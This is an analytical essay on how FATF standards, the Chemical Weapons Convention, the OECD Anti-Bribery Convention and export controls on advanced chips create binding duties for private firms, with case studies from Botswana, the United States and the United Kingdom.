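Many more countries have adopted the required laws than apply them effectively. According to FATF figures reported by CoinGeek, a crypto trade site, 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations in the FATF's previous round of evaluations, up from 36% in 2012. The corresponding figure for effectiveness was 21%.

The gap is widest in poor countries. FATF President Giles Thomson said that assessors had given the lowest grade to 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries, an average of about nine out of eleven per country. Six such grades are normally enough to refer a country for review. Without the special treatment that the FATF gives these countries, most would probably qualify for review on effectiveness alone.

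The 84% figure does not show why the systems fail. A small state may have a sound statute but only a few investigators who can read a company's accounts. Or the standard may be poorly suited to an economy where most people use cash and few have a bank account. More training would help with the first problem but do little about the second.

Botswana shows how fast a country can improve its laws on paper. It isn't one of the least developed countries, but its evaluation in 2017 was dreadful, and the FATF grey-listed it the following year. Parliament passed more than 20 acts related to the Recommendations in a single meeting in 2018. They covered banking, terrorism, drug trafficking and the proceeds of crime, and even chemical and nuclear weapons. Mokgothu gives the ratings before and after:

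| Rating on the 40 Recommendations | 2007 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Largely compliant | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Partially compliant | 13 | 14 | 17 |
| Non-compliant | 17 | 23 | 3 |
| Not applicable | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The World Bank carried out the 2007 evaluation under an older version of the standard, so the decline in ratings by 2017 partly reflects stricter requirements. Good ratings rose from two in 2017 to nineteen in 2019, following the new statutes. The 2019 review covered technical compliance but not whether the laws worked.

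Mokgothu complains that FATF deadlines leave too little time to draft laws properly. Drafters need to understand the problem, study the existing law, design a solution, write the bill and test it against the rest of the statute book. Under a deadline, they are tempted to copy foreign statutes, and parliament has little chance to examine them. Botswana's experience gives this some support. In 2019 President Mokgweetsi Masisi said that the country had passed 25 acts the year before to comply with the Recommendations, and that the government was already amending the Financial Intelligence Act and the trust law to close gaps found by the new review.

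Haste may not be the only reason for those repairs, since the FATF had also changed several Recommendations after the 2017 evaluation. Extra time also did not produce a better law in Botswana, which was among the first four countries to sign the terrorist-financing convention but had not written it into domestic law by 2007.

As a remedy, Mokgothu proposes that the FATF stop grading countries' statutes and assess only effectiveness, so that each country can choose its own legal means. But a government would then gain nothing from passing a law until the law worked, and poor countries, which do worst on effectiveness, would get even worse grades.

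The Tribune reports that the FATF Plenary agreed in October 2026 to introduce tailored assessments for countries with low capacity, so that they can begin with the reforms likely to achieve most. Thomson presented the change as extra support that leaves the standards unchanged. A ministry with five lawyers might be allowed to fix its customer-check law before it writes one on the financing of nuclear weapons. Whether this reduces hurried drafting will depend on the deadlines assessors set for those first reforms.

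### Charities

Some governments go well beyond what the FATF asks, and charities have suffered most from it. Recommendation 8 concerns the risk that terrorists will use non-profit organisations to raise or move money. For years it described the whole sector as particularly vulnerable, which gave governments a reason to regulate all of it. The FATF dropped that description in 2016. Under the current version, countries should identify the organisations at risk, apply proportionate measures to them, and avoid unnecessary restrictions on the rest.

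The Civic Advisory Hub, an African research and advocacy group, studied eight countries and called the usual reaction to a listing "grey list induced panic". Just Security's *Civil Society Donors Should Heed the Risks of FATF Grey List-Induced Panic* summarises its findings. Governments hurriedly passed overlapping laws, banks froze or closed charities' accounts, and donors demanded more paperwork. When officials in Nigeria and Burkina Faso eventually assessed the risk of terrorist financing among charities, they found it minimal for the vast majority. Restrictions in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria outlasted the listings.

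Kenya is the group's example of a rushed law. The FATF listed the country in February 2010 and warned it again in June 2012, and by October Kenya had enacted its Prevention of Terrorism Act. The timing suggests that the warning mattered, but Kenya also had its own reasons to want the powers. Its government had published an anti-terrorism bill as early as 2003, and by 2012 it was fighting al-Shabaab in Somalia.

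In other countries the FATF looks more like an excuse. Stephen Reimer collected cases from Europe and Central Asia in *The FATF's Long Shadow Over Civic Space* (2026), a study for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which campaigns for freedom of association. One case is a Slovak law on non-profits that the government presented as a response to FATF recommendations. The Constitutional Court struck it down. In Republika Srpska, one of the two entities that make up Bosnia and Herzegovina, supporters of a law on foreign-funded groups made similar arguments. Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitutional court suspended that law in 2025.

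A Hungarian bill of May 2025 would have used the anti-money-laundering system to make banks look for foreign funding in charities' accounts. Banks would also have had to treat the heads of charities as politically exposed persons, a category meant for politicians and others whose office gives them unusual opportunities for corruption. The Hungarian bankers' association said the bill was impossible to comply with. The association was more concerned about cost and reputation than civil liberties, but its objections show that regulated firms sometimes resist excessive duties as well as ordinary ones.

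Zimbabwe's government claimed to be following FATF requirements when it proposed a bill to control private voluntary organisations. According to Reimer, appeals to the World Bank helped delay the bill until it lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term. A new version became law in April 2025, three years after Zimbabwe left the grey list.

The FATF acknowledged in 2021 that its standards had "unintended consequences" and started a programme of work on them. It revised Recommendation 8 again in 2023. The new wording lets critics tell assessors that a restrictive law breaches the standard the government says it implements. Coalitions of charities in Kenya and Uganda have begun to submit their own evidence to evaluations.

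The incentives still favour restriction, for nervous ministers as well as authoritarian ones. Recommendation 8 is one of forty and is not among the six that count most. A government that controls its charities too tightly risks little more than a poor rating on it, while one that fails to criminalise terrorist financing properly is much closer to being listed.

### Rules without a vote

Michaelsen and Goldbarsht, whom Mokgothu quotes, object that the FATF's reforms come from "an international institution with little democratic legitimacy and accountability". They were writing about Australia, which has a seat in the Plenary and could block a standard it strongly opposed. Botswana has no seat, nor do most of the jurisdictions the FATF expects to adopt its rules.

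Defenders of the FATF reply that these countries take part through the regional bodies. National parliaments also have to pass the laws and can adapt the details. A country with weak rules can also harm others by attracting stolen money from abroad, so its neighbours have a legitimate interest in its laws.

Those replies justify some outside pressure. The regional bodies also let smaller countries argue against a proposal, but not block it. If FATF's members agree on the proposal, assessors will judge those countries by it, and their parliaments then vote knowing that the country could be listed. Botswana's members of parliament were formally free to reject any of the 20-odd acts in 2018, but they probably didn't have time to read them all.

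Membership does not fully protect a country from being grey-listed. The FATF listed two of its members, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But Australia and the United States left large gaps in their laws for years without being listed, partly because they had the officials and money to make the rest of their systems score well. A poorer country with the same gap usually has many others, so it is more likely to be listed under the same thresholds.

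Guest seats, such as those for Barbados, Namibia and Thailand, let a few more governments attend FATF meetings for a year. Rotating seats with a full part in decisions would answer the objection better, although each additional member would make consensus harder to reach. Leaving does not help a government that dislikes the arrangement, because being outside the FATF's network is itself a ground for review.

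## How does a treaty reach private firms?

A treaty ordinarily binds states, and firms get their duties from implementing legislation, the national statute or regulation that puts an international rule into effect within a country. Australia, for example, left its lawyers and estate agents outside its money-laundering law for two decades. This broke no international law because the FATF standard created no obligation. Under a treaty with the same content, Australia would have been in breach, but a solicitor in Sydney would still have had no duty to identify her clients until the Australian parliament gave her one.

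### From signature to statute

Governments usually sign a treaty before they are bound by it, to signal that they intend to join. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets out the general rules for treaties, requires a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, often given after its legislature has approved. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree. The treaty takes effect, or enters into force, once it meets a condition in its own text, and it then binds the states that have ratified it.

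The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary supplied that ratification in October 1996, and the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 required ratification by five of the ten largest exporters, which together had to account for at least 60% of the ten's combined exports. Governments set this condition because they did not want to stop their own companies from paying bribes while their main competitors kept paying them.

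A treaty's effect within a country depends on that country's constitution. In the United Kingdom, the government ratifies treaties but only Parliament can change the law, so a treaty creates no duties for a British company until Parliament legislates. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions that are suited to bind everyone apply directly and override conflicting statutes. The American constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but courts apply a treaty without a statute only if they consider it "self-executing", meaning designed to work that way.

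Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, for example, an airline is liable to passengers injured in an accident on an international flight. An American court can apply that rule directly, whereas a British court applies it because the Carriage by Air Act 1961, as amended, gives it the force of law in the UK.

Treaties that regulate an industry rarely apply directly to companies, even in countries that allow it. They require "each State Party" to control some activity, but they don't set a fine or name a regulator, so a judge would have little to apply to a company. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court said the Chemical Weapons Convention creates obligations only for states until Congress legislates.

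A state that fails to pass the laws a treaty requires is in breach, even if its parliament is hostile or its legislative timetable is crowded. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, it cannot use its own law as an excuse for not performing a treaty. A government needs no legal defence for falling short of a FATF Recommendation, because the Recommendations are not binding.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

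The Convention bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals needed to make them also have peaceful uses, so its rules had to cover thousands of ordinary factories as well as armies. Its negotiators created an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, to inspect both.

Two articles of the treaty, in the text published by the OPCW, extend its rules to private firms. Article VII requires each party to pass criminal laws that prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids states to do. Those laws must also cover its citizens abroad. Each party must set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and must tell the OPCW what measures it has taken.

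Article VI covers lawful industry. Each party must ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, are used only for permitted purposes. It must also declare the relevant facilities every year and give inspectors access to them. To do this, a government needs some power over the factories' owners, so in practice it needs a law that makes companies report their production and admit inspectors.

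The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but companies do not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals may have large commercial markets, and they have the lightest rules.

### A plant that makes 250 tonnes a year

Suppose a plant in Texas makes 250 tonnes a year of triethanolamine, an ingredient of cosmetics and cleaning products. It is on Schedule 3 because it can also be used to make a nitrogen mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. Two thresholds decide how the treaty's routine checks apply:

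| Yearly production of the chemical on the site | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tonnes or less | No | No |
| More than 30 tonnes, up to 200 | Yes | No |
| More than 200 tonnes | Yes | Yes, if the OPCW selects the site |

At 250 tonnes, the plant is above both. Production is totalled across the whole site, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing it among several buildings. British guidance, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), gives the example of three plants on one site with expected production of 10, 5 and 6 tonnes. No declaration is required, because the total of 21 tonnes is below the threshold.

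The declaration covers the site's name and address, its owner, its main activities and why it makes the chemical. It gives production as a range, in this case 200 to 1,000 tonnes, which protects some commercial information. The treaty's deadlines apply to the government, which must declare past production within 90 days after the year ends and planned production at least 60 days before the next year starts. In the United States, companies report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, and the government combines their reports into a national declaration.

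The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 sites for inspection at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site. It must give the host government at least 120 hours' notice. The inspectors have up to 24 hours to check that production matches the declaration and that the plant is not making any Schedule 1 chemical. They may look at storage areas, feed pipes, reaction vessels and waste treatment. They can see the company's records only if they and the host government agree that this would help.

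A site can receive at most two of these inspections a year, and most receive far fewer. For Schedule 3 sites and sites that make other organic chemicals, the treaty caps a country's yearly total at three plus 5% of the number of such sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 of these sites could receive no more than eight inspections a year. The burden on American companies has been modest. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a review of the first years of inspections, companies reported an average cost of about $24,000 per inspection, 55% less than the bureau had expected.

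### The United States in breach, 1997 to 1999

The Texas plant had none of these duties when the United States joined the treaty. They took almost three years to arrive.

| Date | Step | Effect on the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 1993 | The United States signs | None |
| 25 April 1997 | The United States ratifies | None |
| 29 April 1997 | The treaty enters into force and binds the United States | None |
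| 21 October 1998 | The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act becomes law | Crimes and penalties, but no working system of declarations |
| 30 December 1999 | The Commerce Department issues its regulations | Duty to declare production and admit inspectors |
| 30 March 2000 | Deadline for companies' first declarations | First report due |
| May 2000 | The OPCW carries out its first inspection of private American industry | Inspection possible |

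The treaty gave the United States 30 days from entry into force to make its first declaration. The government sent one in May 1997, but it left out commercial plants because Congress had not yet given the government the power to demand their data. *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency* (Leklem, 1998) describes how the bill granting that power was delayed. The Senate passed a version in May 1997. The House of Representatives then attached it to a bill that the Clinton administration opposed, which imposed sanctions on Russian firms that had helped Iran's missile programme. President Clinton vetoed the combined bill in June 1998, and Congress passed the chemical weapons part in a large spending act that October. The agencies needed another fourteen months to write the regulations.

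Throughout this period the United States was in breach of the treaty, which diplomats called "technical non-compliance". Many other parties were also in breach. By April 1998, only 78 of the 108 parties had submitted declarations, and nearly half of those were late. None of them suffered a formal penalty.

The breach did hurt the United States politically. The OPCW moved some inspections of American plants planned for 1999 to other countries, whose governments resented the extra burden on their own companies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. Several countries reportedly delayed ratification because of the American example. American officials also found it harder to press Iran over its missing declaration, or to question gaps in India's. Senator Joseph Biden told the Senate that inaction had made the country "a violator of the Convention".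 Officials who ignore a FATF Recommendation do not face that accusation. Even with it, the statute took another six months and the regulations took twenty.

Congress also used the statute to weaken what the United States had agreed to. The treaty allows any party to request a "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another country, and that country may not refuse. The American Act lets the President refuse one on national security grounds. It also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Article XXII bars states from opting out of any article through a reservation, but a legislature can get much the same result through the national law it drafts. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) warned that other countries might use the American provisions as an excuse for similar ones.

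Other governments avoided the gap by legislating before the treaty bound them. The United Kingdom passed its Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996 and ratified the treaty the following month.

### How many parties have legislated

Twenty-eight years after the treaty took effect, a third of the parties still lacked complete legislation. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives these figures for 31 July 2025:

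- 130 of the 193 parties (67%) had laws covering all the "initial measures", the minimum that the OPCW expects even of a country with no relevant chemical industry. These include prohibitions, penalties and controls on trade.
- 36 had laws covering some of them.
- 27 had no such law or had not reported one.

Parties report their own status, and the OPCW does not grade how well their laws work. Countries with relevant factories also need measures on declarations and inspections. The OPCW counted 126 parties that had adopted at least one of these measures, including some with no declared factories.

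The number of parties with complete legislation has grown by fewer than two a year since the OPCW (2019) counted 119. At that pace, the remaining 63 would need more than 30 years to complete theirs. Only nine of the 27 parties with no reported law answered the OPCW's request for information in 2025.

Some of these countries have no chemical industry and no obvious reason to hurry. Their officials also mention shortages of staff and expertise. But the FATF asks far more of similar countries and often gets it, at least on paper. The two bodies measure different things, so their figures are hard to compare, but nothing in them suggests that a legal obligation makes parliaments act faster. A country without a law on customer checks may be grey-listed, while the OPCW will send reminders and offer drafting help to a country without a chemical weapons law.

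The OPCW does have stronger powers. Under Article XII, the conference of all parties can suspend a state's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures against it, and refer serious cases to the UN Security Council. In April 2021 Syria became the first party to lose its voting rights, after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. The OPCW restored those rights in July 2026, after Syria's new government opened sites to inspectors (Hiru News, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) points out that Syria had not met every condition set in 2021. Member states were evidently willing to use the penalty flexibly, but they have imposed it only for the use of chemical weapons, and no state has come close to being penalized this way for passing its legislation late.

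### Trade with countries outside the treaty

A treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that has not joined, but it can require its parties to restrict their own companies' trade with that state. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this. Parties may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals to non-parties. Since the end of April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, they also may not import Schedule 2 chemicals from non-parties or export them to non-parties.

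Schedule 3 chemicals may still go to non-parties, but the buyer's government must supply a certificate. If the Texas plant sells triethanolamine to a buyer in Egypt, which has never joined the treaty, the American government must require one from the Egyptian government. The certificate must state the type and quantity of the chemical, who will use it and for what, that the use will be peaceful, and that nobody will pass the chemical on to another country. American law goes further, because a Bureau of Industry and Security rule (2002) requires a licence to re-export Schedule 3 chemicals from one non-party to another, and the bureau generally refuses such applications.

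These rules gave industry a reason to want its government to join the treaty. The main American chemical trade association, whose members would have to accept inspections, campaigned for ratification in 1997 and warned that they could lose up to 600 million dollars a year in exports if the United States stayed out. As more countries joined, a non-party stood to lose more customers and suppliers. The treaty had 87 parties when it took effect, and by February 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security counted 178. Trade was only one reason for this growth, since most countries did not want chemical weapons and had little to lose by joining.

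By 2025, only four UN members had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed it, and Israel had signed but not ratified it. Trade restrictions have not persuaded Egypt or Israel to join, whose governments treat membership as part of the wider balance of weapons in the Middle East.

The FATF's countermeasures also restrict what companies in other countries may do with the target country. But the FATF's members must agree to call for them in each case, and each government then decides how to respond. The treaty's restrictions apply automatically to every non-party, and a party that ignores them breaches the treaty.

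### The Anti-Bribery Convention and Britain's eleven years

The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention is a binding treaty whose parties review one another's compliance, much as FATF members do. Under Article 1, each party must make it a crime to bribe a foreign public official to win or keep business. Article 2 requires parties to make companies liable as well. Article 12 commits them to systematic monitoring, which they carry out through the OECD Working Group on Bribery. Examiners from two other parties lead each review, and the country under review cannot block the report.

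The United Kingdom ratified the treaty in December 1998, and it entered into force in February 1999. British ministers maintained that existing law, mainly three corruption statutes passed between 1889 and 1916, already covered the offence. The Working Group doubted this in its first review. In 2001, Parliament stated explicitly that the old offences covered bribes to foreign officials and bribes that British citizens and companies paid abroad.

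Companies remained hard to convict because prosecutors generally had to show that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" had taken part in the bribery. This was difficult in large organisations where junior employees and agents made the payments. In 2005 the Working Group recommended a new law.

The problem became obvious in December 2006, when the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) dropped its investigation into arms sales by the British company BAE Systems to Saudi Arabia after Saudi officials threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. Article 5 of the Convention forbids parties to let national economic interest or relations with another state influence such decisions. Two campaign groups challenged the SFO in court and won at first, but in July 2008 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, reversed the ruling. The judges found that the SFO's director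 would have stopped the investigation whether or not this was compatible with Article 5, and that British law entitled him to do so, so they did not need to decide what Article 5 meant.

The Working Group held a special review of the United Kingdom and published a very critical report in October 2008. The group warned that British companies might face extra checks from business partners and development banks if the law did not improve. This threat was similar to the one behind the FATF's grey list, even though the Working Group already had a binding treaty to rely on.

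Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010, and it took effect in July 2011. Section 7 makes a company guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors no longer have to find a guilty director. The offence also covers foreign companies that do part of their business in the UK. UK companies thus acquired these duties more than eleven years after the treaty had bound their government.

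The critical reviews probably helped, since the new Act addressed the weaknesses they had identified. But the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had recommended replacing the old statutes as early as 1998, and the BAE affair had embarrassed ministers at home. It is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### The American pause of 2025

The United States banned foreign bribery in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, long before the treaty. American companies complained that their foreign rivals could still pay bribes and, in countries such as Germany, deduct them from tax. Successive American governments therefore pressed other countries to adopt similar laws, which led to the Convention.

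On 10 February 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to review its existing cases under the Act and to open no new ones for 180 days unless the Attorney General approved an exception. He argued that excessive enforcement was harming American companies' ability to compete. In April, shortly before trial, prosecutors dropped their case against two former executives of the technology company Cognizant.

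The department resumed enforcement on 9 June, under new guidelines. Prosecutors were to prioritize bribery linked to drug cartels, bribery that had cost American companies business, and threats to national security. New investigations needed approval from a senior official. Some cases went ahead, and in November 2025 Comcel, a Guatemalan telecoms company, agreed to pay about $118 million to settle one.

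The order arguably breached Article 5, which bars national economic interest from influencing enforcement, because that interest was a stated reason for the order. A change of priorities is not a breach in itself, since the article leaves prosecutors their usual discretion and no prosecutor can pursue every case. A court is unlikely to settle the matter. The Convention does not provide for one, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction.

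The Act stayed in force during the pause, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge, so a later administration could still prosecute payments made in 2025. Other countries' laws also still applied, so an American company with business in London could be prosecuted under the British Bribery Act. In March 2025 prosecutors from the United Kingdom, France and Switzerland announced a joint task force against international bribery and corruption. That gave companies a reason to keep their compliance departments, although these three countries together have brought far fewer cases than the United States.

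### What did the binding form add?

At almost the same time, in March 2025, the same American administration retreated from a non-binding standard by exempting American companies from reporting their owners, contrary to what the FATF recommends. Unlike the pause, which may have breached a treaty, the exemption could not have breached one. In practice, the treaty did not prevent the pause, and both retreats drew criticism from the United States' peers.

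The early history of the Anti-Bribery Convention is better evidence that it matters whether an agreement is binding. In 1994 OECD governments adopted a non-binding recommendation that asked members to take effective measures against foreign bribery. Three years later, hardly any country apart from the United States had made foreign bribery a specific crime. After the treaty, all the parties did. Governments feared that their own exporters would lose contracts if competitors' governments failed to act, and a legal promise made the others' commitments more believable. Abbott and Snidal count this among the advantages of hard law, which gives governments more to lose if they go back on a commitment.

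However, the treaty differed from the 1994 text in more than legal force. The 1994 text was vague about what countries should do, while the treaty defined the offence and brought regular peer reviews. The FATF's record suggests that a precise, non-binding recommendation with the same reviews might have done nearly as well. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that when a treaty provides for little review of national laws, many countries do not write the laws it requires.

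A treaty can also give a national legislature powers it would otherwise lack. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law on migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain, even though lower courts had struck down an earlier law that was not based on a treaty. Australia's federal parliament can also rely on treaty obligations to legislate on matters that would normally belong to the states. A non-binding standard is a weaker basis for such legislation. This difference matters mainly in federations, and only when the central government has no other relevant power, such as one over trade.

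None of this guarantees enforcement. In 2022 the campaign group Transparency International classed only two of the 47 exporting countries it examined, the United States and Switzerland, as active enforcers against foreign bribery, though most of the 47 were parties to the Convention. Like the FATF's members, these parties found it much easier to pass a law than to enforce it against their own companies.

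### When international rules reach firms more directly

Some international rules bind firms without a separate national statute. EU regulations are the best-known example, but they depend on an unusually close union of states with a common legislature and court.

A treaty can also reach private firms through contracts, as it does in deep-seabed mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, no state owns the seabed minerals beyond national waters. A company that wants to explore for them must sign a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body in Jamaica. The contract sets out the company's duties, such as environmental monitoring and annual reports. The Authority can fine the company for serious violations, or suspend or end the contract. Disputes can go to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, where the company itself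 can be a party.

National law still has a role, because a state party must sponsor the company. The chamber held in a 2011 advisory opinion that the sponsoring state must have laws and administrative measures to make the company comply. But the contract binds the company directly. This works because the Authority controls something the company wants, an internationally recognised right to the minerals.

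A company may seek that right elsewhere. The United States has never joined the Convention, and it has a 1980 statute for licensing American companies to mine the deep seabed. In April 2025 the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a licence under that statute. Other subsidiaries of the firm held contracts with the Authority. The Authority objected that no state may grant such rights on its own.

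Development banks also bind firms by contract. A company that works on a project financed by the World Bank has to accept the Bank's rules on fraud and corruption, and the Bank can bar it from future projects if it breaks them. Since 2010 the World Bank and four regional development banks have generally enforced one another's longer bans. After a bribery scandal, the German engineering company Siemens agreed in 2009 to stay out of World Bank business for two years. The Bank could secure this agreement without a new statute, but only because Siemens wanted Bank-financed contracts.

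### Speed, amendment, exit and remedy

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Anti-Bribery Convention | FATF Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect between states | Signed January 1993, in force April 1997 | Signed December 1997, in force February 1999 | Crypto standard begun October 2018, completed June 2019 |
| Changes to the rules | Main text: no party votes against, and all that voted in favour ratify. Lists of chemicals: a faster procedure without ratification | Normally, all parties ratify | Consensus of the Plenary |
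| Exit | 90 days' notice, with reasons | One year's notice | No notice needed, but leaving the FATF's network is a ground for review |
| Failure to legislate | Breach of international law | Breach of international law | Broken political commitment |
| Main response to failure | Reminders and help, with suspension of rights in reserve | Critical peer review | Critical peer review, then listing, and countermeasures in the worst cases |

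The FATF is faster than a treaty at the international stage, because no parliament has to approve a new standard before it applies. Its advantage is smaller when measured by how long it takes for a firm to have a duty. The Texas plant got its duties less than three years after the chemical treaty took effect, while the exchange in Frankfurt waited five and a half years for the EU's version of the crypto travel rule. In both cases, legislators and regulators had to act first. Negotiators can also write a treaty quickly when they already agree on its substance. OECD governments wrote the Anti-Bribery Convention in about six months, after discussing the subject for years.

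A treaty can also be flexible if its technical details are in an annex that is easier to amend. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change to the lists of chemicals passes if the OPCW's executive council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the full conference can decide, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. In November 2019 the parties added the Novichok nerve agents, one of which had poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury the year before. The change took effect in June 2020 and bound all parties without ratification. Here too, governments had to update their own laws, and five years later the OPCW was still advising them on how to do it.

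The FATF can change any part of its standards in one meeting, but every member must normally agree. The chemical treaty requires less agreement, since a two-thirds majority can overrule an objector. States accepted that for a list of chemicals because they had already ratified the principles behind it.

All three arrangements are legally easy to leave. A party can withdraw from the chemical treaty on 90 days' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. No party has left. Formal withdrawal would be conspicuous and would trigger the trade restrictions. A government that wants to escape its obligations will usually find it easier to stay in and enforce the law less, as the United States did with foreign bribery.

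Remedies should in theory be a treaty's clearest advantage, but with regulatory treaties they are seldom worth pursuing. Under general international law, a state injured by a breach can demand that it stop, claim compensation, and in some cases suspend its own obligations in return. If a British company wins a contract in Nigeria with a bribe, a French competitor may lose money, but the French government would have to show that the loss came from a defect in British law. Suspending France's own ban on bribery in response would make the problem worse. The parties to the Anti-Bribery Convention therefore rely on published criticism, much as the FATF does, but unlike the FATF they cannot also threaten to list a country.

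## What law already binds chipmakers and cloud providers in several countries?

Companies that make advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, already have binding duties in dozens of countries. These duties come mainly from export controls, which are national laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. The controls on advanced AI chips are not based on a treaty. Some chip-related controls began as entries on a non-binding international list, and others as national measures that a few governments coordinated. The most far-reaching are American rules that apply to factories and data centres in other countries. Companies that rent out computing power had few comparable duties until November 2026, when the United States issued a rule on remote access to chips.

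### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, is a group of 42 states that maintains a list of weapons and a list of dual-use items, meaning goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Like the FATF, it has no founding treaty and decides by consensus. Members agree to control the listed items through their own laws, but each government decides for itself whether to grant a particular export licence. China is not a member, and neither is Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips.

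Wassenaar has no equivalent of a mutual evaluation or a grey list. Members tell one another about some of their sales and refusals, but nobody grades their laws or publicly names members whose laws fall short. They still write the list's entries into law, probably because most of them already wanted such controls. Many had belonged to an earlier Western group that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. A common list also gives each government some assurance that its exporters won't lose sales to competitors in other member countries. Wassenaar is therefore good evidence that a non-binding list can become binding on firms when governments already agree, but we can't infer much from it about how a reluctant government would respond.

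The EU systematically copies the Wassenaar list into its own, which also implements the controls of four other international arrangements and is set out in the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025). The EU list is an annex to an EU regulation, so it directly binds exporters in every member state. The official *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) names the Wassenaar edition of 5 December 2024 as one source of the changes, which the EU published eleven months later. In the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025), a letter W marks the entries that come from Wassenaar.

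Some governments outside the Wassenaar Arrangement also adopt its controls. The United Arab Emirates is not a member, but its Cabinet's *Schedule of Goods Subject to Control and Non-Proliferation* (2025) implements them.

### From the list to an exporter

One Wassenaar entry covers mask blanks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. A mask carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and EUV light reflects off it onto a silicon wafer. A blank is a mask that has not yet been patterned. The entry applies to blanks that have a reflective coating of molybdenum and silicon, are specially designed for EUV lithography, and meet an industry standard called SEMI P37. The American entry, reproduced in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, has the same criteria.

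| | United States | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Export Administration Regulations, entry 3B001.j | Regulation 2021/821, Annex I, entry 3B001.j | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, with item 7 of the table attached to the Export Trade Control Order |
| Exporter's duty | Get a licence for China and other destinations marked on a country chart | Get an authorisation for any destination outside the EU | Get permission before export |
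| Who decides | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | National authorities | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry |

A company in Dresden that wants to sell mask blanks to a chip factory in Shanghai must first get an authorisation from Germany's export control office, which may refuse or add conditions. If the company ships without one, it can be prosecuted under German law. A sale to Japan is easier, because an EU-wide general authorisation covers most listed items sent to Japan and a few other close partners. Japan's export rules matter more for this product, since two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make most of the world's EUV blanks.

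### Controls without Russia's agreement

Russia belongs to Wassenaar, which decides by consensus, so it can veto changes to the control list. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have complained that it blocks important new entries. The FATF's members dealt with a similar problem by suspending Russia in 2023, but Wassenaar's members have not suspended it. Although the list still changes from year to year, governments that wanted controls on newer chipmaking tools had to arrange them outside Wassenaar.

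The United States acted first, in October 2022, when BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could still supply the Chinese customers that American toolmakers had to turn away. The American government pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow, and in January 2023 news outlets reported that the three governments had reached an agreement, which none of them published.

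Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls from 23 July 2023. Its rules don't mention China, and exporters need permission for every destination, though the procedure is lighter for 42 friendly countries and regions. On 1 September, the Netherlands began requiring export licences for certain lithography and deposition machines. The lithography machines come from ASML, a Dutch company that dominates the market. The Dutch government could act without the rest of the EU because Article 9 of Regulation 2021/821 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security.

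That October the United States revised its own equipment controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the additions as an apparent attempt to match the Dutch and Japanese measures.

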